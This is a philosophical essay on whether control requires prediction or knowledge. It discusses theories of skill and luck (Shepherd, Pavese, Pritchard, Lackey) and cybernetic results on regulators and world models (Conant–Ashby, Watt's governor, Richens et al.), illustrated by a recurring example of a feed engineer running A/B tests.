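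None of these accounts requires the agent to forecast what a particular attempt will do. Kelley's condition on outside mechanisms comes closest, because it is hard to use something as a means without some idea of what it might do. In her theory, foresight can also affect what counts as an aim. If a commander bombs an ammunition plant knowing that civilians will die, Kelley counts the deaths as something he aims at in her broad sense, even though he does not intend them. So an engineer who releases a ranking that she foresees will make people angry may control their anger on Kelley's theory. On Shepherd's account, the engineer controls their anger only if it is part of her plan, whether or not she foresees it.

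### Skill with and without knowledge

Shepherd thinks that knowledge is often critical for skill but not necessary for it. A professional darts player knows more than an amateur about stance, grip and where to direct his attention, so he can choose from more and subtler plans when he aims at the same spot, which makes him more likely to hit it. But on Shepherd's view, his skill consists in succeeding often because he is good at forming plans and carrying them out. Someone who did as well in the same way without the knowledge would also be skilled.

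His examples include a man who can clench his fist intentionally but does not believe that he can. Another is the tennis player Björn Borg, who as a boy spent hours hitting a ball against a garage door and seems to have built up his skill without any instruction. Pavese replies that the question is whether lessons could have made Borg better still. She thinks that verbal instruction can improve any genuine skill, as studies of surgery, swimming and music suggest, and that it does so by changing what people believe.

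She also points to experiments in which people do a familiar job with an unfamiliar tool, such as turning a screw with a coin. According to the leading theories, people can do this because they know what the blade of a screwdriver does and can see that the coin has a similar edge. Shepherd can include unfamiliar tools among the circumstances in which he measures success, but Pavese objects that this does not explain why skilled people succeed with them.

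This is a good objection to treating a success rate as an explanation of skill. It does not show that control requires knowledge, because it concerns how people become reliable in new situations. Someone who tried everything in her pockets until the coin turned the screw would probably take longer, but by the end the screw would be just as much under her control. Shepherd agrees that knowledge makes people more flexible in unusual circumstances.

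### Rare successes and easy ones

*APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency* (Frost, Paul and Shepherd 2021) contains two philosophers' objections to the book and Shepherd's replies. Kim Frost begins with Shepherd's story about his last school basketball game. His team was a point ahead with little time left when an opponent, nervous and with his back to the basket, flipped the ball up with a wild spin. It crawled along the rim and went in. Shepherd says that making the shot was not an intentional action, because the player could hardly ever have repeated it.

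Frost disagrees. The player knew where the basket was and threw the ball towards it because he wanted to score, so scoring was not like winning a lottery. Frost adds the more extreme case of a would-be murderer with late-stage Parkinson's disease who fires blindly into a dark room, hoping that his victim is there. His aim is very unreliable, but if he kills the victim, it is first-degree murder. Frost concludes that people can do something intentionally without having much control over it.

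Shepherd replies that the player intentionally threw the ball towards the basket but had too little control over making the shot to have made it intentionally. He says that moral judgements about the murderer should not guide a theory of intentional action, since someone may be fully responsible for a death he did not bring about intentionally in the theory's sense. Shepherd's reply seems more convincing for the basketball player than for the murderer, who did exactly what he set out to do. Frost's examples challenge the link between control and intentional action, on which Beddor and Pavese rely when they derive Anscombe's claim. But the examples count little against the view that control is reliable success, because Frost accepts that clumsy successes are uncontrolled.

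The opposite difficulty is that some intentions succeed whatever one does. Shepherd imagines an angel balanced on the head of a pin who wants to fall off. Its intentions produce only random movements, but any movement will make it fall. He accepts that when the angel falls this way, nothing has gone wrong between its intention and its success. Sarah Paul objects that the same reasoning would apply to a man who intends to spill his drink and does so only because the thought unnerves him, since a drink is very easy to spill. Shepherd answers that real drinks are not quite that easy to spill, and that if a nervous spill and a calm one did go the same way in all similar circumstances, there would be no difference left to explain.

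Pavese thinks that the view fails if it accepts such cases. In her example, Alvin does not want to win a fair lottery, but he buys a ticket to please his father-in-law, who organises it. He plans to lose by buying a ticket, and he succeeds in almost all circumstances, yet it is absurd to say that he controls the result. Pavese's own theory avoids this conclusion if, as is commonly held, nobody can know in advance that a particular ticket in a fair lottery will lose.

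Alvin's case shows that a high success rate is not enough for control, but it can be ruled out without appealing to knowledge. He would have lost even if he had wanted to win, so he fails Bishop's condition. He also had almost no effect on whether he lost, and Chin and colleagues exclude goals that are bound to come about anyway. An A/B test makes a similar correction, because it counts only the difference between the two groups as the effect of the engineer's change.

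### Susie and the engineer

Neither correction helps with Hawley's example of Susie, who smokes to annoy Joe but annoys him only because she taps on the packet. Joe would have been calm without her, so his annoyance was not inevitable. If she had wanted to leave him in peace, she would not have lit a cigarette or tapped on the packet, so she meets Bishop's condition too.

Shepherd's measure can be applied to her goal, which is to annoy Joe, or to her whole plan, which is to annoy him with smoke. In her usual circumstances, her success rate is 1 for the goal but 0 for the plan, because the smoke never annoys him. Shepherd allows both kinds of measurement, and his remarks on strange successes suggest that he would accept the rate of 1 as well as the 0. He imagines a basketball player whose shots keep bouncing unexpectedly on the rim and dropping in, and says that this route is normal for that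 player if it reliably works.

It still seems wrong to say that Susie is simply in control of Joe's mood, partly because she would fail with someone else's packet. But even if she only ever smokes from her own, something seems to be missing, and we cannot identify it from a success rate.

Susie's problem is that she is wrong about which of her actions has the effect, not that she lacks a correct theory of why her method works. A person with completely false ideas about electricity still controls a light, since she is right that pressing the switch turns it on and wrong only about what happens in the wall.

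Suppose the feed engineer gives comments more weight because she thinks people enjoy a lively discussion. The test shows that people open the app on more days. In fact, they come back because the app feels faster, since posts with many comments tend to be plain text, which loads quickly. Nobody suspects this. The engineer is wrong about why her change works but right that it does, so she is more like the person at the light switch than like Susie.

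She would be more like Susie if the new weights did nothing. Perhaps people come back because she deleted a slow line without noticing while editing the code. The test compares the whole new version with the whole old one, so it would lead her to attribute the effect of the deletion to the weights. Susie could run a similar test. If she tossed a coin each evening to decide whether to smoke, she would find that Joe is much more annoyed when she does, and the result would strengthen her mistaken belief about the smoke.

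The engineer can release the new version and get the higher metric without knowing any of this. Her mistake causes trouble when she relies on it, for example by giving comments still more weight and expecting another gain. But she would test that change too, find no gain and discard it. She raises the metric the way she plans to, by keeping whatever raises it in a test, whereas Susie's plan depends on the smoke. The recruit with the manual is even less like Susie, because the recruit has no theory about users that could be wrong.

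## What separates control from luck

A sceptic might say that the recruit with the manual is just lucky. Whether that is fair depends on what luck is. One appealing view is that people control what they are likely to achieve and are lucky when they achieve something unlikely.

### Butler's puzzle

In the late 1970s the philosopher R. J. Butler posed a problem in the journal *Analysis* that makes the odds of success look like a poor guide to whether an outcome was controlled or lucky. Brown throws a die in an ordinary game, hoping for a six, and gets one. Nobody would say that he threw the six intentionally. On another occasion he puts one cartridge into a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at Smith and pulls the trigger, hoping to kill him. If Smith dies, most people would say that Brown killed him intentionally, although the chance of success was one in six both times.

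Many readers answered that killing is wrong and throwing a six is not. Butler called this nonsense, because Brown could just as well have shot a bottle intentionally. In *The Butler problem revisited*, Nadelhoffer (2004) gave undergraduates short versions of the story, with 40 students for each question. In one version, a six sets off a bomb in the building where Smith is. The table shows how many said Brown did each thing intentionally.

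| What Brown did | To win a game | To kill Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Rolled a six | 10% | 55% |
| Reached his goal with the die | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Reached his goal with the revolver | 75% | 92.5% |

Part of the puzzle comes from comparing a means with an end, as Alfred Mele and Steven Sverdlik had already pointed out. Rolling a six is a means, like firing the gun, whereas killing Smith is an end, like winning the game. The students' answers about the two ends were much closer together. But Butler was wrong to dismiss morality, since the wish to kill raised the figure in every row. For rolling a six, it rose from 10 to 55 per cent, although Brown had no influence on how the die landed in either story.

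Mele suspected that people wrongly assume anyone who is to blame for something must have done it intentionally. Nadelhoffer therefore first asked another group about a drunk driver who kills a family of five. The students blamed him heavily, but 92 per cent said he did not kill the family intentionally. When they went on to the story about the bomb, 47.5 per cent still said Brown rolled the six intentionally. So the word "intentionally" is an unreliable guide to control, because whether people use it seems to depend partly on what they think of the deed.

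In *Killing People Intentionally, by Chance*, Davies treats the die and the revolver alike with respect to control. Once Brown has pulled the trigger, he has no control over whether the gun fires. Davies still thinks the killing is intentional if Brown had a general intention to kill Smith and would have taken other opportunities to do it, though it isn't intentional that he kills Smith on this particular occasion. The distinction fits the feed engineer, who intends to raise the metric and doesn't care which change does it.

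But Davies overlooks a difference between the gun and the die. If the loaded chamber comes up, Brown hits Smith because he aims well, whereas rolling a die takes no skill. A poor batter may also succeed one time in six, but his rate would fall if he shut his eyes. We can't tell from the odds of success how much it depends on the person.

### Luck as lack of control

Luck may simply be the absence of control. Wayne Riggs and others argue that an event is lucky for someone if it matters to her and is beyond her control. Riggs traces the idea partly to debates about moral luck, which concern whether people deserve more blame when something beyond their control makes their actions turn out worse.

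Sunrise is an awkward case for this theory, because nobody controls it, yet it isn't lucky that the sun rises each morning. Riggs replies that people can exploit events they don't control. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luck* gives his example of two prisoners whose captors believe that a solar eclipse is an order from the gods to stop sacrifices. Only one prisoner knows this, and she also knows that an eclipse will begin at the moment of the execution. Riggs thinks the other prisoner is lucky to be released, but the one who knew is not, because she was in a position to exploit the eclipse.

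But if the eclipse would have freed her whether or not she knew about it, she only foresaw her release. She would have had some control over it if she had used what she knew, for instance by arguing with her captors until the sky went dark. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone buys a ticket in a fair lottery, and a being that can calculate the whole future tells her that her ticket will win. Despite this perfect forecast, she is just as lucky to hold that ticket as she was before.

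Broncano-Berrocal defends a version of the theory with two kinds of control in *Luck as Risk*. A person has effective control over something when she competently brings it into a desired state, usually by influencing it. She has tracking control when she monitors it and can therefore act if necessary. For example, a pilot who has switched on the autopilot does not influence the plane, but it is not beyond her control as long as she watches the instruments and could take over in turbulence. Broncano-Berrocal also counts farmers as having tracking control over the sun, because they can't influence it but can sow their crops in reliance on it.

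The pilot seems the better example because she could change the plane's course, whereas relying on the sun gives the farmer at most control over his harvest. Tracking also requires more foresight from the farmer, who needs to expect several months of sunshine, while the pilot may only need to notice what the plane is doing now.

Broncano-Berrocal thinks that the odds of a result don't settle whether it is lucky. He compares an ordinary lottery, which has one winner, with a lottery that has the same number of tickets but only one loser. Someone who loses the second lottery had an excellent chance of winning, and most people would say that she had very bad luck. Ticket holders have no control over the draw in either lottery.

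Steven Hales argues against defining luck as lack of control. Even the best batter in history, he says, doesn't control whether he hits the ball, since the pitches and the fielders are not up to him. The definition would therefore make all his hits lucky, which is absurd. The obvious reply is that Hales sets too high a standard for control. Rachel McKinnon avoids the question of whether a player controls a single hit. If a basketball player can expect to make 90 per cent of her free throws, McKinnon attributes that rate to skill and any departure from it in an actual run of shots to luck. She adds that nobody can know which particular shots were lucky.

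We cannot use the theory that luck is lack of control to determine whether the recruit is in control, however plausible the theory is about lotteries. On that theory, we would have to know whether she is in control before we could say whether she is lucky.

### Luck as what could easily have gone otherwise

The main rival theory, whose best-known defender is Duncan Pritchard, defines luck without mentioning control. On this theory, an event is lucky if it happens but would not have happened in many very similar situations. Philosophers call this the modal theory because it concerns what could have happened. The similar situations must share the relevant starting conditions. For example, when we ask whether a lottery winner was lucky, we consider situations in which she has the same ticket and the draw is still fair, but the balls fall differently.

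Riggs objects that there is no principled way to choose which conditions to keep the same. Pritchard answers that luck is a vague notion, and that an analysis of it shouldn't be more precise than the notion is. Shepherd measures control by the success rate in well-selected circumstances, which also leaves open how to select them.

It is also unclear how many of the similar situations must turn out differently for an outcome to count as luck. Pritchard suggests close to half, but a man who survives a round of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers seems lucky, even though he would have survived in most of them. Neil Levy concludes that fewer need to turn out differently when more is at stake, since a poker player who wins a dollar at the same odds does not seem lucky. E. J. Coffman replies that we would then be lucky each time we survived a flight.

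Pritchard finds it plausible that lucky events are, roughly, events beyond the agent's control, and sees no obvious conflict between this and the modal theory. But suppose somebody has secretly rigged a lottery in your favour. Whoever rigged the draw is in control on either theory, but the theories disagree about whether you are lucky to win. Pritchard doesn't count your win as luck, because it could not easily have failed to happen. On the control theory you are lucky, because you had no influence on the result.

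### The demolition worker

Jennifer Lackey argues in *What luck is not* (2008) that both theories are mistaken. In her best-known case against luck as lack of control, a worker designs a system to blow up a warehouse. A mouse chews through the wires, but the current comes back by accident, and when the worker presses the button the warehouse blows up as planned. Lackey thinks the worker controlled the explosion and that it was also a matter of luck.

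Coffman and Levy reply that Lackey has put the luck in the wrong place. Coffman gives the example of a lifeguard who comes to work very early by accident and sees a swimmer drowning. He is lucky to be in a position to save the swimmer, but a competent rescue would not itself be luck. Levy argues similarly in *What, and where, luck is* that the luck in Lackey's cases comes before the event she describes, and that the event itself is only fortunate. Broncano-Berrocal instead distinguishes two kinds of control. In Lackey's explosion case, the worker had effective control because she pressed the button, but no tracking control because she had failed to check the wires.

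If the current came back before the worker pressed the button, Coffman and Levy seem to be right. By then the system worked, so whether the warehouse blew up depended on whether she pressed the button. But she had less control than she thought over whether the warehouse would come down that day, since her plan would have failed without the accident. She was lucky to be in control, which is not a contradiction. Similarly, the feed engineer may be lucky to have a good idea, but once a test has shown that it works, it is hardly luck that the metric rises when she releases it.

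### Deer and simulators

The archer whose arrow hits a real deer behind a lifelike statue has a different kind of luck. In the original case, *Deer Hunting*, she is Artemis, the goddess of the hunt, and her shot is expert, but she has no control over killing a deer. Beddor and Pavese attribute this to her not knowing that she was shooting one.

Carter and Shepherd accept the verdict but not the explanation. They use Ernest Sosa's case of Simone, a trainee pilot. Trainees wake up strapped into a cockpit and can't tell whether it belongs to a real plane or a simulator. Simone wakes up in a real plane and shoots its targets accurately. On a common view of knowledge, she does not know that she is hitting real targets, because she could so easily have been in the simulator. Still, she seems to control her shots, certainly far more than a novice who wakes up in the same seat and misses most of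 the targets.

Artemis has intervening luck, which comes between a person's action and its result and makes up for something that has gone wrong. Simone has environmental luck, which means that nothing goes wrong but, in those surroundings, something easily could have. The standard example of environmental luck is a driver who looks at a real barn without knowing that all the other "barns" in the district are painted fronts.

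To show that this difference matters, Carter and Shepherd change the story of Artemis. She now sees ten real deer, chooses one, and hits it, as she reliably does from that distance. Unknown to her, invisible force fields surround the other nine and would have deflected her arrow. By the common view, she again doesn't know that she is shooting a deer, but the shot seems to be under her control.

If a failure that nearly happened were enough to remove control, people would control very little. In another of their examples, a woman dances the macarena while a maniac on the other side of the world flips a coin to decide whether to blow up the planet. It lands tails. She could easily have died before the dance ended, but she still controlled her steps. To answer the objection that the bomb would have destroyed the dancer and not just interfered with her control, they add a patient whose hand is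 paralysed by a drug that wears off at noon, much sooner than usual. At noon he clenches his fist and seems to control it, although he would have failed in most similar cases.

Carter and Shepherd claim only that some luck in the surroundings is compatible with control, and they take no position on whether Simone hits the targets intentionally. Beddor and Pavese could also reply that she does know what she is hitting. Surveys have found that most people without training in the theory of knowledge say the driver knows he is looking at a barn. The reply would defend Beddor and Pavese's theory against the Simone case but not against the cases of Rapinoe and Rose, who miss too often to know that they will succeed.

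Keeping what the person does the same and changing the lucky part shows why only intervening luck clearly removes control. If the hidden deer behind the statue moves a few yards, Artemis's perfect shot kills nothing, but her shot at the tenth deer still hits if the nine protected deer move. Simone's luck is in which cockpit she woke up in. Once she is in the plane, her aim determines which targets she hits, though she has no control over whether there are real targets to shoot at.

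### Fred and the ten-digit code

In *Nuclear Reactor*, a case that Beddor and Pavese take from Mele and Paul Moser, Fred is alone in the control room of a reactor that is about to explode. He knows that he can prevent the explosion only by entering a ten-digit code into a computer, but he has no idea what the code is. He decides that trying something is better than doing nothing, types the first ten digits that come into his head, and shuts down the reactor.

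There are 10¹⁰ possible codes, so if they are all equally likely, Fred's chance was one in ten billion. Under every account of control, he did not control whether he entered the right code, and under both theories of luck, he was extremely lucky. Unlike Sam in the escape room, who was sure of his favourite number, Fred knew that the odds against him were enormous, but predicting his chances correctly gave him no control.

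Now suppose the reactor is stable for the time being, a wrong code does nothing, and Fred may enter as many codes as he likes. He starts at 0000000000 and counts upwards. After *n* codes, the chance that he has found the right one is *n*/10¹⁰, which reaches 1 at the end of the list. He is therefore certain to shut the reactor down, but he can't predict which attempt will do it. He will know that the next code must work only if every other code has failed.

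This changed because Fred can recognise success, errors cost him nothing, and he has enough time. Each of these matters:

- If the computer locked after three wrong codes, his chance would be three in ten billion, however patient he was.
- At one code per second, the whole list would take him about 317 years. A machine that tries a million codes per second would finish in under three hours, but if the reactor were going to explode in ten minutes, the machine would get through only 6 per cent of the list.
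- If the right code shut the reactor down and the next wrong one started it again, Fred would have to notice when to stop. (If the reactor stayed off, he could work through the list blindfolded.)

He would also have to keep track of which codes he had tried. If he typed codes at random, with repeats, his chance of success after ten billion attempts would be about 63 per cent. The list of options also has to include one that works. Fred knows that his does, but the feed engineer has no guarantee that any change she could make will raise the metric, and her mistakes can do harm or go unnoticed.

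Like Bill's twenty darts, Fred's many poor chances add up to a very good one, but this doesn't make any single success less lucky. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman so skilled in combat that each of the billions of mercenaries hunting her has very little chance of killing her. One of them will very probably succeed, and whoever does will probably have been lucky. But someone who had hired them all could hardly call her death an accident. Fred is like the employer with respect to the reactor and like a mercenary with respect to each code.

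Fred cannot predict the result of any change, but he can predict the result of the procedure very well. Suppose a colleague on the night shift finds a note telling him to enter the next number until the alarm stops, and follows it without wondering whether it will work. Like the recruit, he has not predicted even the result of the procedure, but he will shut down the reactor just as surely as Fred.

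The colleague's success doesn't seem to be a fluke if he would follow the note, and so succeed, in nearly all similar situations. He may be lucky that somebody left a good note, as the lifeguard was lucky to be early, but by Coffman's reasoning that doesn't make the shutdown lucky. The same goes for the recruit, who may be lucky that her company has a good manual. Anyone who denies that she controls the metric therefore has to give a reason other than luck.

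## Whether a regulator needs a model of what it regulates

Someone who denies that the recruit controls her metric might cite "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", a 1970 paper in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things) that offers a proof of the claim in its title. If that claim is true, and if models yield predictions, then anyone who reliably controls an outcome must be able to predict it, perhaps without realising they can. But many simple controllers look like counterexamples.

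### Correction without a model

Suppose a machine doubles its input and adds 3, and we want an output of 10. A controller sets the input, but its builder didn't know the 2 or the 3. The controller repeatedly measures the output, subtracts it from 10 to get the error, and raises the input by 0.3 times the error. At an input of 0, the output is 3 and the error is 7. The controller raises the input by 2.1, which gives an output of 7.2 and an error of 2.8. The next two errors are 1.12 and 0.45. Each correction leaves 40 per cent of the previous error, so the output gets as close to 10 as we like without anyone calculating the required input.

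The 3 does not affect whether this works. If it becomes a 5 once the output has settled at 10, the output jumps to 12, and the errors shrink towards zero, running −2, −0.8, −0.32 and so on. But the 2 matters a great deal, as the table shows.

| Change in output per unit of input | Errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7, 2.8, 1.12, 0.45 |
| −2 | 7, 11.2, 17.9, 28.7 |
| 8 | 7, −9.8, 13.7, −19.2 |

If one unit of input changes the output by *b*, correcting by 0.3 times the error multiplies the error by 1 − 0.3*b* each time, so the error shrinks only if *b* is between 0 and about 6.7. When *b* is −2, every correction pushes the output the wrong way. When *b* is 8, the corrections go the right way but overshoot by more each time. Choosing a correction that works therefore requires knowing the direction of the effect and an upper limit on its size. Correcting by only 0.1 times the error works for any *b* between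 0 and 20, but takes longer when *b* is small.

A person applying this rule by hand could forecast only that raising the input will raise the output by less than some maximum. She might not even be able to forecast that, because the rule works whenever the effect has the right direction and stays below the maximum, whether or not anyone believes it does. She could find the direction of the effect by raising the input a little and looking at the output, as in an A/B test.

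### Watt's governor

In the late 1780s James Watt began to fit his steam engines with a governor, which kept the speed steady when the load or the steam pressure changed. Two hinged arms with heavy balls at their ends hang from a vertical spindle that turns with the engine's flywheel. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms sink and the valve opens.

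Like the controller with the unknown machine, the governor must act in the right direction and not too strongly. With the linkage reversed, a small increase in speed would open the valve and the engine would race. If the governor reacts too strongly, the engine "hunts", meaning its speed swings up and down. In 1868, James Clerk Maxwell worked out the conditions under which such swings die away.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous outside engineering in his 1995 article *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* A computer doing the same job would repeatedly measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate how far to move the valve, and move it, using symbols that represent the speed or the pressure at each stage. Watt's governor has no such stages, and its arms and the engine act on each other continuously. Van Gelder argued that it regulates the engine without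 representing anything, and he thought that the mind might work more like the governor than like a computer.

Van Gelder argued that the angle of the arms does not represent the speed of the engine. His reasons were that the two correspond neatly only once the engine has settled, since the arms take time to move, and that we can explain everything the governor does with equations for how they affect each other, without using the idea of representation. In the main reply, from 1998, William Bechtel argued that the angle does represent the speed, because the governor uses it as a stand-in. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so the arms turn it into a height that can.

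Bechtel's reply seems right, since it is hard to explain why the governor has arms without mentioning that they register the engine's speed. But on his view they register only the current speed, or the speed a moment ago. No part of the governor represents what the speed would be if the valve closed, so it has no world model, meaning an internal representation from which one could predict the effects of actions. Which of the two philosophers is right therefore matters little to whether control requires prediction.

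Designing the governor did not require foresight either. Watt knew that less steam makes an engine slower, but a tinkerer who didn't know this would have ended up with the same governor by trying the linkage both ways round and keeping the one that worked.

### Conant and Ashby's theorem

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" in 1970. They considered a system that can be in one of several states, each with a fixed probability, and a regulator that responds to the state with some action. The state and the action together determine the outcome. Suppose the weather outside a greenhouse is cold, mild or hot, with equal probability, and the regulator can turn on a heater, do nothing, or turn on a fan. If it responds correctly to each kind of weather, the greenhouse is always at 20 degrees.

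Conant and Ashby rated a regulator by the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how varied and unpredictable they are. If the greenhouse is always at 20 degrees, the entropy is zero. If the regulator does nothing and the greenhouse takes on three temperatures equally often, the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A good regulator makes the entropy as low as possible.

Suppose that in hot weather the regulator sometimes turns on the fan and sometimes doesn't, and the two choices lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always making the choice whose outcome is already more common overall. So in any given weather, all the actions a best regulator takes must lead to the same outcome, and it might as well stick to one of them. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to the same state with the same action, so its actions are a function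 of the system's state. Conant and Ashby called this function a model.

Their title claims more than this. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", so it doesn't apply to every good one. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between two equally good fans keeps the greenhouse temperature just as steady, but its actions are no longer a function of the weather. Low entropy is also a strange standard for a good regulator, because a greenhouse that is always at 45 degrees meets it as well as one that is always at 20.

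The most serious problem is with the word "model", which Conant and Ashby apply to a function that specifies only what the regulator does in each state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that this function may be constant. If the greenhouse walls are so thick that the weather makes no difference, the best regulator can do the same thing every day, and on Conant and Ashby's definition this still counts as a model of the weather. Even when the function is not constant, it contains nothing about what would happen if the regulator did something else.

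Control theory has a more careful result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, summarises it as saying that a controller can cancel a given class of disturbances perfectly and robustly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. The principle holds for linear systems, but for nonlinear ones only under extra conditions.

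The controller with the unknown machine cancels the constant disturbance of 3 completely because it keeps its last input until a new error appears. But if the 3 grows by 1 at every step, the output settles about 1.67 too high. To remove this error, the controller would need a second memory that tracks how fast the disturbance is growing. The slogan is therefore partly true, since perfect correction requires the controller to match the pattern of the disturbance. But approximate correction doesn't require this, and the "copy" of a constant disturbance is only a stored number.

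### Models that an observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues keep the claim that a good regulator needs a model, but change what counts as having one. They begin with an agent and an environment that affect each other in discrete steps, and a set of good states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if there is some collection of good states that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it.

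For example, suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. Once a minute, a thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heating off if it is 22 degrees or more and on if it is less. If the room starts at 22.5 degrees with the heating off, it cools to 21.5, the heating comes on, the room warms to 22.5, and the cycle repeats. An observer can describe the thermostat as believing that the room is between 22 and 23 degrees when the heating is off, and between 21 and 22 when it is on. These beliefs are true at each reading, and they change from one reading to the next just as a reasonable person's would if she knew how fast the room warmed and cooled.

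Virgo and colleagues prove that whenever an agent is a good regulator in their sense, an observer can ascribe beliefs to it that are consistent with a model of its environment and on which it always expects to stay within the good states. The proof is short because the beliefs redescribe the regulation. The observer starts with a closed set of combined agent and environment states, meaning one that the system never leaves. For each internal state of the agent, the observer takes the agent to believe that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the set. The beliefs update consistently if and only if the set is closed.

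This makes the theorem very general, but it also allows the model to be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state. An observer can ascribe to it the unchanging belief that the door is somewhere it should be. A detective who rules out suspects one by one is at the other extreme, since the beliefs ascribed to her would reflect what she has learned. Most systems lie somewhere between the two. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers of regulators should begin by building a model.

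The recruit might fit such a description. If she always kept her metric within some range, an observer could ascribe a model of the app's users to her, but we could not infer from this whether she could forecast anything. The theorem also assumes a deterministic system, and her users are not deterministic.

Ruffini also changes the definition of a good regulator. He counts a regulator as good if turning it on shortens the shortest computer program that could produce the record of outcomes. For example, a steady temperature takes a shorter program than a fluctuating one. If the regulator shortens this program by Δ bits and shares M bits of information with the world, the probability of that pair of world and regulator is at most a constant times 2^(M−Δ), so the bound halves for each bit by which M falls short of Δ. The probability comes from a formal assumption that shorter programs are more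 likely, so exceptions are improbable but not impossible. One exception is a heavy lid that muffles any machine, which makes the sound record very simple even though the lid contains almost no information about the machine. Sharing information with something is also different from predicting it, since a key shares information with its lock but doesn't predict it.

### What an agent's choices reveal

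Richens and colleagues prove something much closer to the claim that a regulator needs a model of what it regulates, but for agents that can pursue many different goals. They wrote partly in response to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model.

The environment has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent can choose among at least two actions. An action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. Goals are sequences of steps that the agent has to complete now, next or eventually. A cleaning robot's goal might be to eventually reach the kitchen and then immediately turn on the dishwasher. Goals can also offer a choice,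 such as to repair a machine or to find an engineer who can. The length, or depth, of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

The agent need not be perfect. It has a failure rate δ if, for every goal of up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem is that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the probabilities that govern its environment. If an action leads to a particular next state with probability *p*, the estimate is off by at most

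√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a probability of one half and a perfect agent with goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.07. If the agent has only half the best possible success rate, the limit rises to 0.10, but it falls to 0.01 if that agent's goals can be up to 10,001 steps long. With goals that long, the error is at most 0.07 even for an agent with one hundredth of the best possible success rate. Rare events are an exception, since an imperfect agent can ignore them without doing much worse.

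### How the extraction works

Suppose pulling a lever turns a lamp green 30 per cent of the time, and we want to find this out from a robot's behaviour. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press button A and then pull the lever ten times with the lamp turning green at most *k* times, or it can press button B and then do the same with the lamp turning green more than *k* times. We only need to observe which button it presses.

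If *k* is 2, the chance of getting more than two green lamps is 62 per cent, so a perfect robot presses B. If *k* is 3, the chance of getting at most three is 65 per cent, so it presses A. Trying each *k* in turn shows us where the robot switches from B to A, and from this we can tell that the lamp turns green about three times in ten. With a hundred pulls, the robot would switch at 30, and the formula would give an estimate of 0.295. With ten pulls, a robot with a failure rate of one half could switch at 2, 3 or 4, because when *k* is 2 or 3 either button gives it at least half of the best possible chance. Less competent agents therefore reveal less about how often the lamp turns green, but longer goals make up for this.

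For each of these goals, the robot's first action is in effect a bet about how often something will happen. If it presses A and the lamp then turns green five times in a row, it can't go back and press B. Feedback is useless here, so the robot needs a good forecast to succeed, like the gunner in Dennett's examples and unlike the pilot. Richens and colleagues mention that the agent has to solve these tasks without repeated attempts.

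Many other goals in the same environment require no knowledge. Since the agent can get from any state to any other, an agent that chooses its actions at random is certain to reach any given state eventually. If it can also stop when it gets there, it has the kind of control that Fred has over the reactor when he can try every code. The theorem shows that an agent needs something equivalent to a predictive model to do well at every goal in a rich set, including those where it must commit itself in advance. It does not show that one must predict a system to steer it into a chosen state.

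Richens and colleagues also prove a second result, for agents whose goals concern only the very next state. Even if such an agent is perfect, nobody can derive a useful estimate of a probability from its behaviour. If it has to choose the lever more likely to turn the lamp green, it makes the same choice whether the chances are 30 and 20 per cent or 90 and 10. It needs only to rank the options, just as the controller with the unknown machine needs the direction of an effect but not its exact size.

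### Extraction in practice

To test the extraction, Richens and colleagues used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, then tried to recover the probabilities from the agents' choices. The table shows the average error for goals of different maximum lengths.

| Longest goal | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
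|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. But all of these agents planned with an explicit model they had built from experience. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method can recover an existing model, but not that agents built without a model develop one.

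It is also debatable whether information in an agent's choices amounts to a world model. Suppose a robot has an enormous table of what to do for every goal in every situation. If the entries are good enough, we can calculate the probabilities from them, so by the theorem's standard the robot has a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, would disagree. They define a world model by what happens inside a system, and note that a program could predict every next position in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves, without having a model of the game in any helpful sense. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes the model, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows what it contains.

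### Replies from 2026

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never acts at random and always sees the state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions. We can still recover the probabilities from an agent that acts at random, though less precisely, if its failure rate is below one half. At one half, the agent could choose a button by tossing a coin, and we would learn nothing from its choices.

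The result for agents that can't see the state is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that the best strategy for the goals in his proof is to choose the first action carefully and then move at random. The agent only has to work out which of the two bets is better, and it can win without finding out that it has won. The result fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes, in which case an agent may be perfect without knowing anything about the world behind its observations. Cifuentes suspects that the result may also fail if speed matters, since moving at random is slow.

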